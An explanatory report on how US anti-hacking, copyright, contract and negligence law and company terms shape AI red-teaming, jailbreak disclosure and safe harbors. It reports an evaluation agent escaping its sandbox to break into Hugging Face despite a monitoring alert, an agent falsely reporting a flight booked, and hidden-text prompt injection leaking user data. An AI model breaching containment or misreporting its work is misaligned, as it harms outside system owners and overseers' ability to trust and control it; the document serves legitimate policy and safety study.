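# How legal risk affects the safety testing of AI systems

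## Who tests AI systems and where the law can reach them

AI safety testing is the search for dangerous abilities and behaviour in an AI system, before or after its release. In some tests, a tester asks the system questions and marks the answers. In others, people try to make the system misbehave, or give it a task and tools and watch what it does. These tests carry legal risk because the tester may break a company's rules, damage somebody else's computers, or write down a danger that later matters in court.

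Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its flaws. The name comes from computer security, where a red team has permission to attack the organisation it is testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI researchers use the term more loosely, for testing with or without the company's consent. This difference matters legally because a hired security tester works under agreed rules, while someone red-teaming a chatbot at home often has only the account terms that every customer accepts.

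An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system acts on its own over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that an agent changes its surroundings as it works, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. The article gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when the database holds no reservation. To catch that error, testers need a working environment in which they can check the agent's report. They usually build one inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the tested system away from real systems. A containment failure occurs when an agent under test reaches real systems outside its sandbox, as happened in July 2026 when models belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

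### Why informative tests are often risky

Released models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so a test that leaves those refusals in place mostly measures the refusals. The developer also needs to know what the model could do for a user who got around them, or for a thief who copied the model and removed them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists models with reduced safeguards, and "helpful-only" models trained to comply with requests, among the things outside assessors need to do a thorough job. In its first disclosure of the July incident, OpenAI described its models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release.

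Testers have the same justification for using hostile prompts. Criminals ignore the terms of service, so a tester who stays within them learns little about what criminals could do with the system.

Realistic tests can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company told him that its model could instead use the open internet to find new flaws. That would save money, but it could easily mean running the test on other people's live systems.

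### The people who run the tests

Developers test their own models. They have the fullest access and an obvious commercial interest in the result. Some also use contracted evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a system by agreement with its developer. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples. Government institutes also test by agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

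Outside testers depend largely on the developer's goodwill for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that because companies open their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers said they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Evaluators who rely on this goodwill may worry more about losing future access than about being sued.

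Independent researchers test a company's AI system without being employed or engaged by the company. They include academics, journalists, artists and hobbyists. They usually see only what the public sees, but because the company did not choose them, it is harder to suspect them of going easy on it.

### Two cases

A graduate student with an ordinary paid account on a public chatbot might spend several weeks writing prompts to get around its safeguards, until it gives answers it should refuse. The company's terms forbid this, and nobody there has agreed to the work. She then publishes a paper with her method, her success rates and some of the prompts. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed company terms in 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others barred this kind of prompting. Researchers had already lost accounts over work done in good faith.

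Suppose a developer's staff want to know how well an unreleased model can hack. They make it less likely to refuse, give it a command line in a sandbox, and instruct it to break into pieces of software. It succeeds on a task when it retrieves a hidden string of text. Some of the tasks may have no solution. The sandbox is not perfectly sealed because the model needs to install software packages. The staff keep full logs, and a contracted evaluator might run part of the test.

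The student has weak permission to use a model but could do little harm, whereas the developer has complete permission to use its own model and could seriously harm strangers.

### Access, harm and proof

Legal trouble can begin with access to the tested system. Most hacking offences centre on accessing a computer without authorization, meaning permission. In the United States the main anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which carries criminal penalties and lets injured parties sue. States have their own versions, such as California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), section 502 of the state's Penal Code. Section 1201 of United States copyright law bans bypassing technical locks on protected works, including software. The student has to worry about all of these laws, because she is using someone else's computers in a way their owner has forbidden.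 Whether a breach of terms amounts to hacking is a separate, harder question. The developer can mostly ignore the issue while the test stays on its own machines. Research that touches only the researcher's own devices generally does not violate the CFAA, according to *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024), a guide to United States law for non-lawyers.

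The developer's legal position is worse when a test harms outsiders. A company that has never heard of the test may find an agent on its servers. According to Park and Albert, studying attacks or trying them in artificial conditions creates no liability under the CFAA, but running them in a way that affects live systems or people could. The injured company might also sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies only to certain activities and products, and it makes the defendant pay for the harm regardless of how much care it took. The student's prompts are unlikely to damage anything directly, though a reader of her paper might misuse them.

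Test records can also become evidence in a lawsuit. An agent evaluation normally produces a transcript of each attempt, with the model's outputs, tool calls and reasoning. If someone sues in the United States, the tester may have to hand over these transcripts in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. They can show what the tester knew and when. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Such an alert does not by itself prove carelessness, but a claimant's lawyer would want to see it.

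Records also help the tester. Brundage and colleagues argue that an independent audit can document reasonable care before anything goes wrong, which is far more persuasive than reconstructing it afterwards. The student's paper could both help and hurt her, because it shows a public purpose and a careful method but also details how she broke the terms. If she works at a public university, people who dislike her research may be able to get her emails through open records laws, without a lawsuit.

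### Crimes, civil wrongs and broken contracts

A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes. Conviction can bring a fine, prison and a criminal record, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors may decline a case even where they believe somebody technically broke the law. A civil wrong lets the injured party sue, usually for money or for a court order to stop the conduct. The claimant generally needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Breach of contract is also a civil matter, but normally only a party to the agreement can enforce it, and someone who never agreed to the terms cannot breach them.

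Liability also depends much on the mental element, the knowledge, intent or recklessness that the law requires to hold someone responsible. The central CFAA offence applies only to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. Bypassing a digital lock can create civil liability under section 1201 whatever the motive, but it is a crime only if done wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. A student with no financial stake is therefore much less exposed to prosecution than to a lawsuit. If she publishes a false statement on a matter of public concern that damages the company's reputation, the company would have to show that she knew it was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility.

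A developer can be negligent without bad intent. Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into a stranger's server, and no employee wanted or expected it to. A prosecutor would struggle to identify anyone who intended the access. But the server's owner could sue for negligence and point to a poorly built sandbox or an alert that nobody followed up.

For AI testers the main possibilities under United States law look like this:

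| Tester | Act | Kind of law | Who can bring the case | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Uses prompts that the account terms forbid | Contract | The company | Account closure without any court case; damages, typically small |
| Independent researcher | Enters non-public parts of a company's computers without permission | Anti-hacking law (CFAA; in California also CDAFA) | Prosecutors; under the CFAA, also anyone who can plausibly claim at least $5,000 of harm | Damages or a court order; on conviction, a fine or prison |
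| Independent researcher | Bypasses a technical lock on copyrighted software | Section 1201 | The injured party; prosecutors if the act was wilful and for gain | Damages or a court order; on conviction, a fine or prison |
| Independent researcher | Publishes a false and damaging factual claim | Defamation | The company | Damages |
| Contracted evaluator | Reveals information covered by a confidentiality agreement | Contract, possibly trade secret law | The developer; prosecutors in some trade secret cases | Damages; loss of future access |
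| Developer or contracted evaluator | Lets an agent escape through careless containment and damage an outsider's systems | Negligence | The outsider | Compensation |
| Developer or contracted evaluator | Knowingly directs an agent at an outsider's live system without permission | CFAA | Prosecutors; the outsider, above the same $5,000 threshold | Damages or a court order; on conviction, a fine or prison |

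One act can fall under several rows. Even if prosecutors decide not to charge a researcher, a company can still sue her.

### Deterrence without a winning case

A legal threat can do a tester considerable harm even if no court ever holds her liable. Her expected loss is roughly q × T + p × L, where q is the chance that someone threatens her, T is the loss from dealing with the threat, p is the chance that she is eventually held liable, and L is the penalty. Even if p is zero, q × T remains. T includes lawyers' fees and months of delay, during which the model under study may go out of date.

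Most companies have good reasons not to sue researchers, since lawsuits are expensive and look bad, but Park and Albert note that in rare cases an organisation may sue while expecting to lose, in order to discourage others. More often, a company sends a cease-and-desist letter, a written demand to stop. The letter has no legal force of its own and its claims may be weak, but ignoring it carries some risk because some courts have treated such a letter, together with contract terms, as a sign that the recipient no longer had authorization.

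The law is also uncertain, because anti-hacking and copyright statutes use broad language and courts have rarely ruled on how it applies to research. Universities and other employers often respond by avoiding risk, even when a method is common and probably legal. A student may find that her university's lawyers, who represent the university rather than her, would prefer a different project.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up, change or keep secret lawful or useful work because they fear legal consequences. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in Britain or the United States, and eight professionals who support such researchers. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) summarises the study and reports that threats were disruptive and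 costly even when their legal basis was doubtful and nobody followed them through. The researchers worked on computing and security in general, so the finding applies to AI testers by analogy, but the terms of service and anti-hacking laws that worried them also apply to a student testing an AI system. Contracted evaluators usually have far less money than the developers they assess, and Brundage and colleagues argue that fear of liability could lead evaluators to turn down the most dangerous systems, where an outside opinion is most valuable.

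Legal risk is useful when it deters unsafe testing. A test that escapes a developer's sandbox can damage servers belonging to people who never agreed to take part. The prospect of compensating them may lead the developer to fix the sandbox first, or to drop a test it cannot contain. It also matters whether testers can reduce their legal risk by being careful. Negligence law aims to allow this by making reasonable care a defence, although nobody can yet say with much confidence what reasonable care requires for advanced AI. A blanket ban on prompts that defeat safeguards applies however careful the tester is. A student who finds a flaw breaches the ban whether she reports it privately first or posts it online within the hour.

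Most proposals for reform would protect testers who meet certain conditions. A legal safe harbor is a promise or rule that shields these testers from legal action. A technical safe harbor is a company's promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts of researchers who test in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for both kinds in 2024. Protected testing is a broader term for any legal arrangement that reduces a tester's legal risk in return for conditions on how the test is done and reported. These conditions are meant to exclude careless tests. Brundage and colleagues favour safe harbors but warn against one that leaves a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a harm that the audit was supposed to cover.

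## Company terms, account bans and voluntary safe harbors

A student who wants to red-team a public chatbot accepts a contract when she opens her account. For ChatGPT, this is OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which prohibits bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". She also agrees to OpenAI's separate *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, which ban "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing".

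The ban on circumventing safeguards covers jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to give answers it should refuse. The ban on unsolicited safety testing, a phrase OpenAI does not define, is stranger because it rules out a kind of research by name. In a passage about training rival models, the policies allow customers to use OpenAI's models for "model evaluation and benchmarking". Someone who runs a standard set of questions and publishes the scores is therefore probably safe, but a student who spends weeks on hostile prompts is probably breaking the rules.

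Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires "prior authorization from Anthropic" for jailbreaking. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an outside analysis, dates the policy's current version to 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also prohibit using Claude for conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover research that harms Anthropic only by embarrassing it.

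Moving to a business account or to Europe would not help the student much. OpenAI includes the same ban on bypassing safety measures in a 2025 version of its agreement for business customers and in its *Europe Terms of Use*.

### From a flagged account to a legal claim

Anthropic monitors how people use its products. If it suspects a violation, it can warn the user, slow her service, or suspend or end her access. Anthropic notes that an automatic block does not in itself indicate a violation, but several weeks of blocked prompts would look much like an attack. OpenAI can close an account if it decides that the user broke its terms or, even without a breach, that her use "could cause risk or harm" to the company or anyone else.

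OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals, but while an appeal is pending, Anthropic forbids the banned user to open a second account or use someone else's. A banned student also loses access to the model for all her other work. She would gain little by suing over a mistaken ban, because both companies cap their liability. OpenAI's cap is $100 or what she paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is the same, except that it counts only the previous six months' payments.

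A company that wanted to go further could claim breach of contract. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration, a private hearing outside court, if the two sides cannot settle within 60 days. A new user can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating her account. Either side can still go straight to court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services", and a company worried about a jailbreak would probably want that order more than money. The company would struggle to prove much financial loss, since the student paid for her account and her prompts damaged nothing.

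Anthropic's consumer terms also require the student to cover the company's losses, including its legal fees, from any breach or "alleged breach" on her part. Many users will not have noticed this risk. OpenAI requires a narrower promise, and only from businesses and organisations, though a university that holds the account might count as an organisation.

### How seven companies compared in 2024

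In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies' policies for one system each: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2, Inflection-1, Midjourney v6 and Cohere's Command. They recorded how much access outsiders had and whether each company had a programme for researchers, a legal safe harbor and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. They also checked whether each company disclosed its enforcement process, gave reasons for penalties and heard appeals.

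Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed signs of an appeals process. Several companies had legal safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as those that give access to other people's accounts. A researcher who got a model to write hate speech had no such protection. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so either company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked.

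Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most of them at Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, which makes it hard to judge how common the bans were or whether some were justified. They described one artist whose work showed that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. The artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to start again. Midjourney warned in its terms at the time that if users knowingly infringed intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

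More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the call for legal and technical safe harbors. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety in response to an early draft of the paper. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI promised to protect research on "model issues" if the research followed its policy. A year after the comparison, however, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protection for outside testers.

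### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

The main change since then is that OpenAI and Anthropic pay selected outsiders to attempt jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 and free access to a model for testing. Both companies want universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of dangerous requests. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

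People outside these programmes have fewer options. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March, mainly for problems with agents. For example, it covers hidden text that tricks a user's agent into leaking her private data, if the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, as did OpenAI's November 2025 policy on security flaws. A student who got ChatGPT to help with fraud could still submit her finding to the bounty, because OpenAI may consider a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

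Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an article published by AI Frontiers in August. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers.

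Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found no way to describe a method rather than a single bad answer. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting model issues. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

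By mid-2026 a researcher with a jailbreak to report had these routes:

| Company | Route | Open to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology bounty | Accepted applicants | The non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic | Biology bounty | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment; one model and one type of harm |
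| Google | Feedback and legal-complaint tools in the product | Any user | No guarantee of a response |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Anyone | No formal programme for jailbreaks |
| Meta | No dedicated route | – | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

Anthropic's channel for hacking-related jailbreaks is the most generous of these. Researchers sign no confidentiality agreement, can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the company is open about hacking jailbreaks and closed about biological ones. That is plausible, but another possible reason is that software makers can patch a flaw after someone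 publishes it, while a published recipe for a pathogen has no equivalent fix.

### What the confidentiality agreements cover

Once the student signs up for a bounty, she can jailbreak the model within the programme's scope without breaching the usage policy, because the company has asked her to. But she can now breach a different contract by publishing what she finds.

Anthropic lets participants say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need consent to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or details of the safeguards, test questions or models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's rule as "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither clause, as quoted, has an end date.

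In ordinary computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually keeps it secret for a limited period, often 90 days, while the company fixes it, and then publishes. OpenAI's first bug bounty was fairly close to this. Participants had to wait for OpenAI's permission to publish, which the company aimed to give within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Anthropic still takes a similar approach to conventional security flaws. Under its disclosure policy, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the company supports researchers' right to publish and asks them only to coordinate the timing.

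There is a decent argument for keeping some jailbreaks secret for longer. A software patch normally fixes a specific flaw, but a developer may block one version of a jailbreak and leave a close variant working. Publishing the full prompts could then help someone find the variant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that prompts and harmful outputs should stay confidential. They object to agreements that also stop a researcher from saying in general terms that she jailbroke a model, even after the company has fixed the problem.

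Barton-Cooper and Gleave also worry about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. If a student reports one to Anthropic under its bounty, it is unclear whether she may then warn OpenAI. If her agreement prevents this, OpenAI's users could remain exposed to a danger that she and Anthropic both know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these agreements to explicitly allow researchers to tell other affected developers and government bodies.

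Another complaint is about how companies grade submissions. Anthropic judges them against an internal rubric at its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI awards smaller prizes for partial success at its discretion. A developer that advertises how well its model withstands attacks has some reason to underrate a successful attack. A participant who thinks this has happened cannot publish the jailbreak to let others judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose making the rubric public and letting participants appeal to an independent expert.

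A longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's process. FLARE-AI still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

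### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

A company could promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbor) without promising not to close their accounts (a technical safe harbor). For most researchers, an account closure is more likely than a lawsuit.

Longpre and colleagues drafted model wording for both kinds of safe harbor. In the legal version, a company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It declares their testing "authorized" under the CFAA, gives up claims under section 1201 of copyright law, and waives any of its terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

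In the technical version, the company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. It will not restrict research merely because the results may hurt its interests. It offers a transparent appeal and restores accounts it closed by mistake. In return, the researcher tests only the systems the rules cover, reports flaws promptly and keeps details confidential for an agreed period. If she comes across other people's data, she must stop, report it and delete her copies.

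Both promises depend on who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. If the company alone decides, her protection is weakest after an embarrassing discovery, when she needs it most. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company not have sole discretion over this decision. They would let the researcher justify her conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. For account bans, where a court case would take far too long, they suggest that outside reviewers help with appeals.

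### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It must also support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorized work. The protection covers only AI systems the organisation owns or controls.

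HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers and researchers, describes a framework that covers attempts to bypass safety measures and tests for unintended outputs, both of which many older safe harbors leave out. To qualify, researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who demands money in exchange for silence has not acted in good faith. If the organisation and the researcher disagree about less obvious conduct, the organisation may not decide alone, and both should look to established research practice. The organisation also may not withdraw protection retroactively from research that qualified.

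This is a clear improvement on the "sole discretion" clauses of 2024, but it is optional. HackerOne applies its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default in new programmes, while customers must opt in to the AI version. Adopting it does not add systems to a programme's scope, so the student still has to check that the company has listed the model she wants to test. None of the announced promises expressly protects her account, although an exemption from the terms would remove the usual ground for closing it.

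HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the framework. Its press release mentions Anthropic only in a general list of customers, and Anthropic's use of HackerOne to run its biology bounty does not show that it has adopted the AI safe harbor. Adopters display a badge on their programme pages, so a researcher can check each company's page before testing.

A company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor, but it may still help the researcher, since the company's statement that she had permission makes it harder to argue that her access was unauthorized. The Justice Department also announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

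A developer's promise not to sue does not bind third parties. Suppose a student tests a developer's shopping agent and the agent damages an online store. The developer can excuse her for breaking its own rules, but it cannot waive the store owner's right to sue, and can at most help with her defence.

### Misuse, privacy and cost

Companies have reasonable grounds to keep some control over who tests their models. A terrorist seeking instructions for a weapon may type the same words as a student checking whether a chatbot provides them, and either can claim to be a researcher. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more open reporting, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. A developer that closes an account quickly may stop an attack before it succeeds.

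Testing can raise privacy concerns too, because a tester looking for leaks may find the personal information of someone who never agreed to take part. Reading applications, checking identities and hearing appeals also costs money. Longpre and colleagues suspect that some researchers never hear back from access programmes partly because there are few staff to handle a backlog of applications. They acknowledge that the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor is distinguishing researchers from malicious users without notable cost to developers.

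Supporters of safe harbors reply that a company can judge testers' conduct afterwards. A safe harbor protects only people who followed its rules, so criminals can't gain protection just by calling themselves researchers. The rules can also require testers to leave other people's data alone, which addresses much of the privacy objection.

This argument is convincing for lawsuits, because a company loses very little by waiting to see what a tester did before deciding whether to sue. It is less convincing for account bans. If a developer leaves a suspicious account open and the user turns out to be malicious, the developer cannot take back the information the user got from the model.

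Longpre and colleagues offer two ways around this problem. The developer could suspend accounts first, then promptly review each case and restore the account of anyone who was doing real research. This takes fairly few resources, but an honest researcher may lose weeks of work. Alternatively, universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them, so the institutions would take over much of the checking from the developer. But a company that chose the institutions could leave out its critics, and an artist or hobbyist might not belong to any of them.

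Developers already approve some users in advance. Anthropic, for example, runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that let approved applicants use its models with adjusted safeguards. Although these programmes do not give general permission to jailbreak Claude, they make it harder to argue that a developer cannot sort legitimate specialists from other users at a bearable cost.

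## Anti-hacking and copyright law for people who probe a model

A student who breaks a chatbot's terms can lose her account, but anyone who brings a hacking claim against her must normally show that she entered a computer, or part of one, without permission. That is easy to show when someone logs in with a stolen password, but much harder when a paying customer types an unwelcome prompt into the company's own chat box.

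The CFAA contains close to a dozen separate grounds of liability and no exemption for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes. (Some other countries have written a defence for researchers into their hacking laws.) Four of its provisions matter most to someone who attacks a model:

| Provision | Conduct | Mental element | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
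| (a)(2)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | Intent to access | The person obtains information |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, information, code or command | Knowing transmission and intent to cause damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorization | Intent to access and recklessness about damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorization | Intent to access | Damage and loss |

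### The easier elements

Suppose the company accuses the student under (a)(2)(C), the general ban on getting information through unauthorized access. The computer she accessed must be a "protected computer". Courts apply this term to any computer connected to the internet, as *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) explains, so the servers behind a public chatbot qualify. She must also have obtained information, but reading it on a screen is probably enough, even if she saved nothing.

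The mental element is not much harder to prove. The researcher must have intended to get the access she got, but nobody has to prove that she wanted to harm or defraud the company. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), conclude that good motives would not protect a researcher who bypassed a login without permission. The provision on reckless damage requires more. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) advises companies that test with reduced safety controls to document their risk assessment and containment measures, because these records can be an effective answer to an accusation of recklessness.

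A private claimant normally needs to show at least $5,000 of loss within a single year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing damage and restoring systems, plus revenue lost while a service is down. A company could reach the threshold quickly, for example if two engineers who cost $100 an hour spend 25 hours each working out what the student did.

Some courts have accepted investigation costs like these. But the Supreme Court indicated in 2021 that loss means technological harm, such as corrupted files, and some lower courts have since been stricter. In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed a claim by X, the social media company, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had studied hate speech on the platform. X had spent money investigating the research, but the research had not harmed its systems. A company's claim might fail for the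 same reason if its only expense was studying a jailbreak that did not harm its systems.

Prosecutors don't need to prove any loss under (a)(2)(C). A first offence normally carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if, for example, the offender acted for financial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000.

### Van Buren and the meaning of authorization

Most of the argument is therefore about authorization. Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether people violated the CFAA if they had permission to use a computer but used it in a forbidden way. Some courts found a violation only if the person had bypassed a technical barrier. Others accepted a breach of contract as enough. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) says this turned the CFAA into a "super-charged civil tort claim" against anyone who broke a website's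 terms.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who searched a police database in return for money. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work, and the government argued that his corrupt purpose meant he had exceeded his authorized access. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to him, such as files, folders or databases. The Court described this as a question of whether the gates are up or down, meaning whether the person may enter an area, regardless of his reason for entering.

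OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" restricts what the student may do with access that the company has given her. After Van Buren, breaking such a rule should not by itself violate the CFAA, although it may still breach her contract.

In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can limit access to a computer, or whether contracts and policies can too. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes the ruling as not fully resolving the old disagreement over the law's scope. A company could try to exploit this by rewriting its ban on jailbreaks as a limit on access, so that anyone who attempts one loses all permission to use the service.

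According to Park and Albert, contract terms alone are unlikely to persuade a court that the student's access was unauthorized, but a company that blocks her personally has a better argument. If it closes her account and she opens another, she can hardly claim she thought she still had permission. Even then, requiring an account is not much of a barrier if anyone with an email address can get one. Park and Albert treat the legal effect of technical blocks, such as an IP address ban, as unsettled.

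Courts have also struggled with systems that their owners left open by accident. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several western states, concluded in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that collecting data from public web pages is probably not access without authorization. That same year, lower courts let CFAA cases go ahead over a misconfigured server and over an online folder that anyone with its address could open. A researcher who finds an unprotected test version of a model cannot safely assume that a missing password means permission.

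### Sandvig and testing under false pretences

A year before *Van Buren*, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., heard *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case about academics in a position much like the student's. They wanted to find out whether job websites discriminated by race or sex, but feared prosecution because they planned to create fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. They claimed a First Amendment right to "engage in harmless false speech", as quoted in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an audit of YouTube's recommendations.

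The court read the CFAA as applying to someone who gets past a real authentication gate, such as a password requirement that limits access to those entitled to the information. Breaking a consumer website's terms was not enough. Since the planned research was not a crime on this reading, the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the researchers had the right they claimed.

Sandvig is useful to AI testers because it concerned research into discrimination, where researchers often have to pretend to be somebody else, much as a student does when she tells a chatbot that she is a 50-year-old job applicant. The decision does not bind other courts, but Van Buren supports a similar conclusion. The YouTube audit cited both cases when it discussed whether breaking the site's terms could violate the CFAA.

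### Whether a refusal is a closed gate

Neither case involved a computer whose restrictions a user could get around with words. Albert and colleagues examine prompt injection, their term for any input that makes a model act against its designer's wishes, including jailbreaks. In a typical application, a filter first checks the user's prompt and blocks some requests. The application then adds a system prompt, written instructions that users normally can't see, and sends everything to the model. Another filter checks the answer before the user gets it. A company could describe any of these steps as a gate.

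Whether the student gets past a gate depends on what counts as a separate "area" of the system. Albert and colleagues find support for two readings in Van Buren. Under one, based on passages about *entering* an area, the student enters nothing new, because she stays in the chat box and the model sends something out to her. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret, which may be wrong but is not breaking in.

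Other passages in Van Buren are about *obtaining* information located in an off-limits area, which someone could do without entering that area. If the model's training data is off limits, the student might exceed her access by getting the model to reproduce it. On the broadest version of this reading, a simple safety filter is enough to put information off limits. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

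Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* takes a much narrower view, in which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies only when people hack to gain access they don't have. In 2025, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* still called the matter a significant open question.

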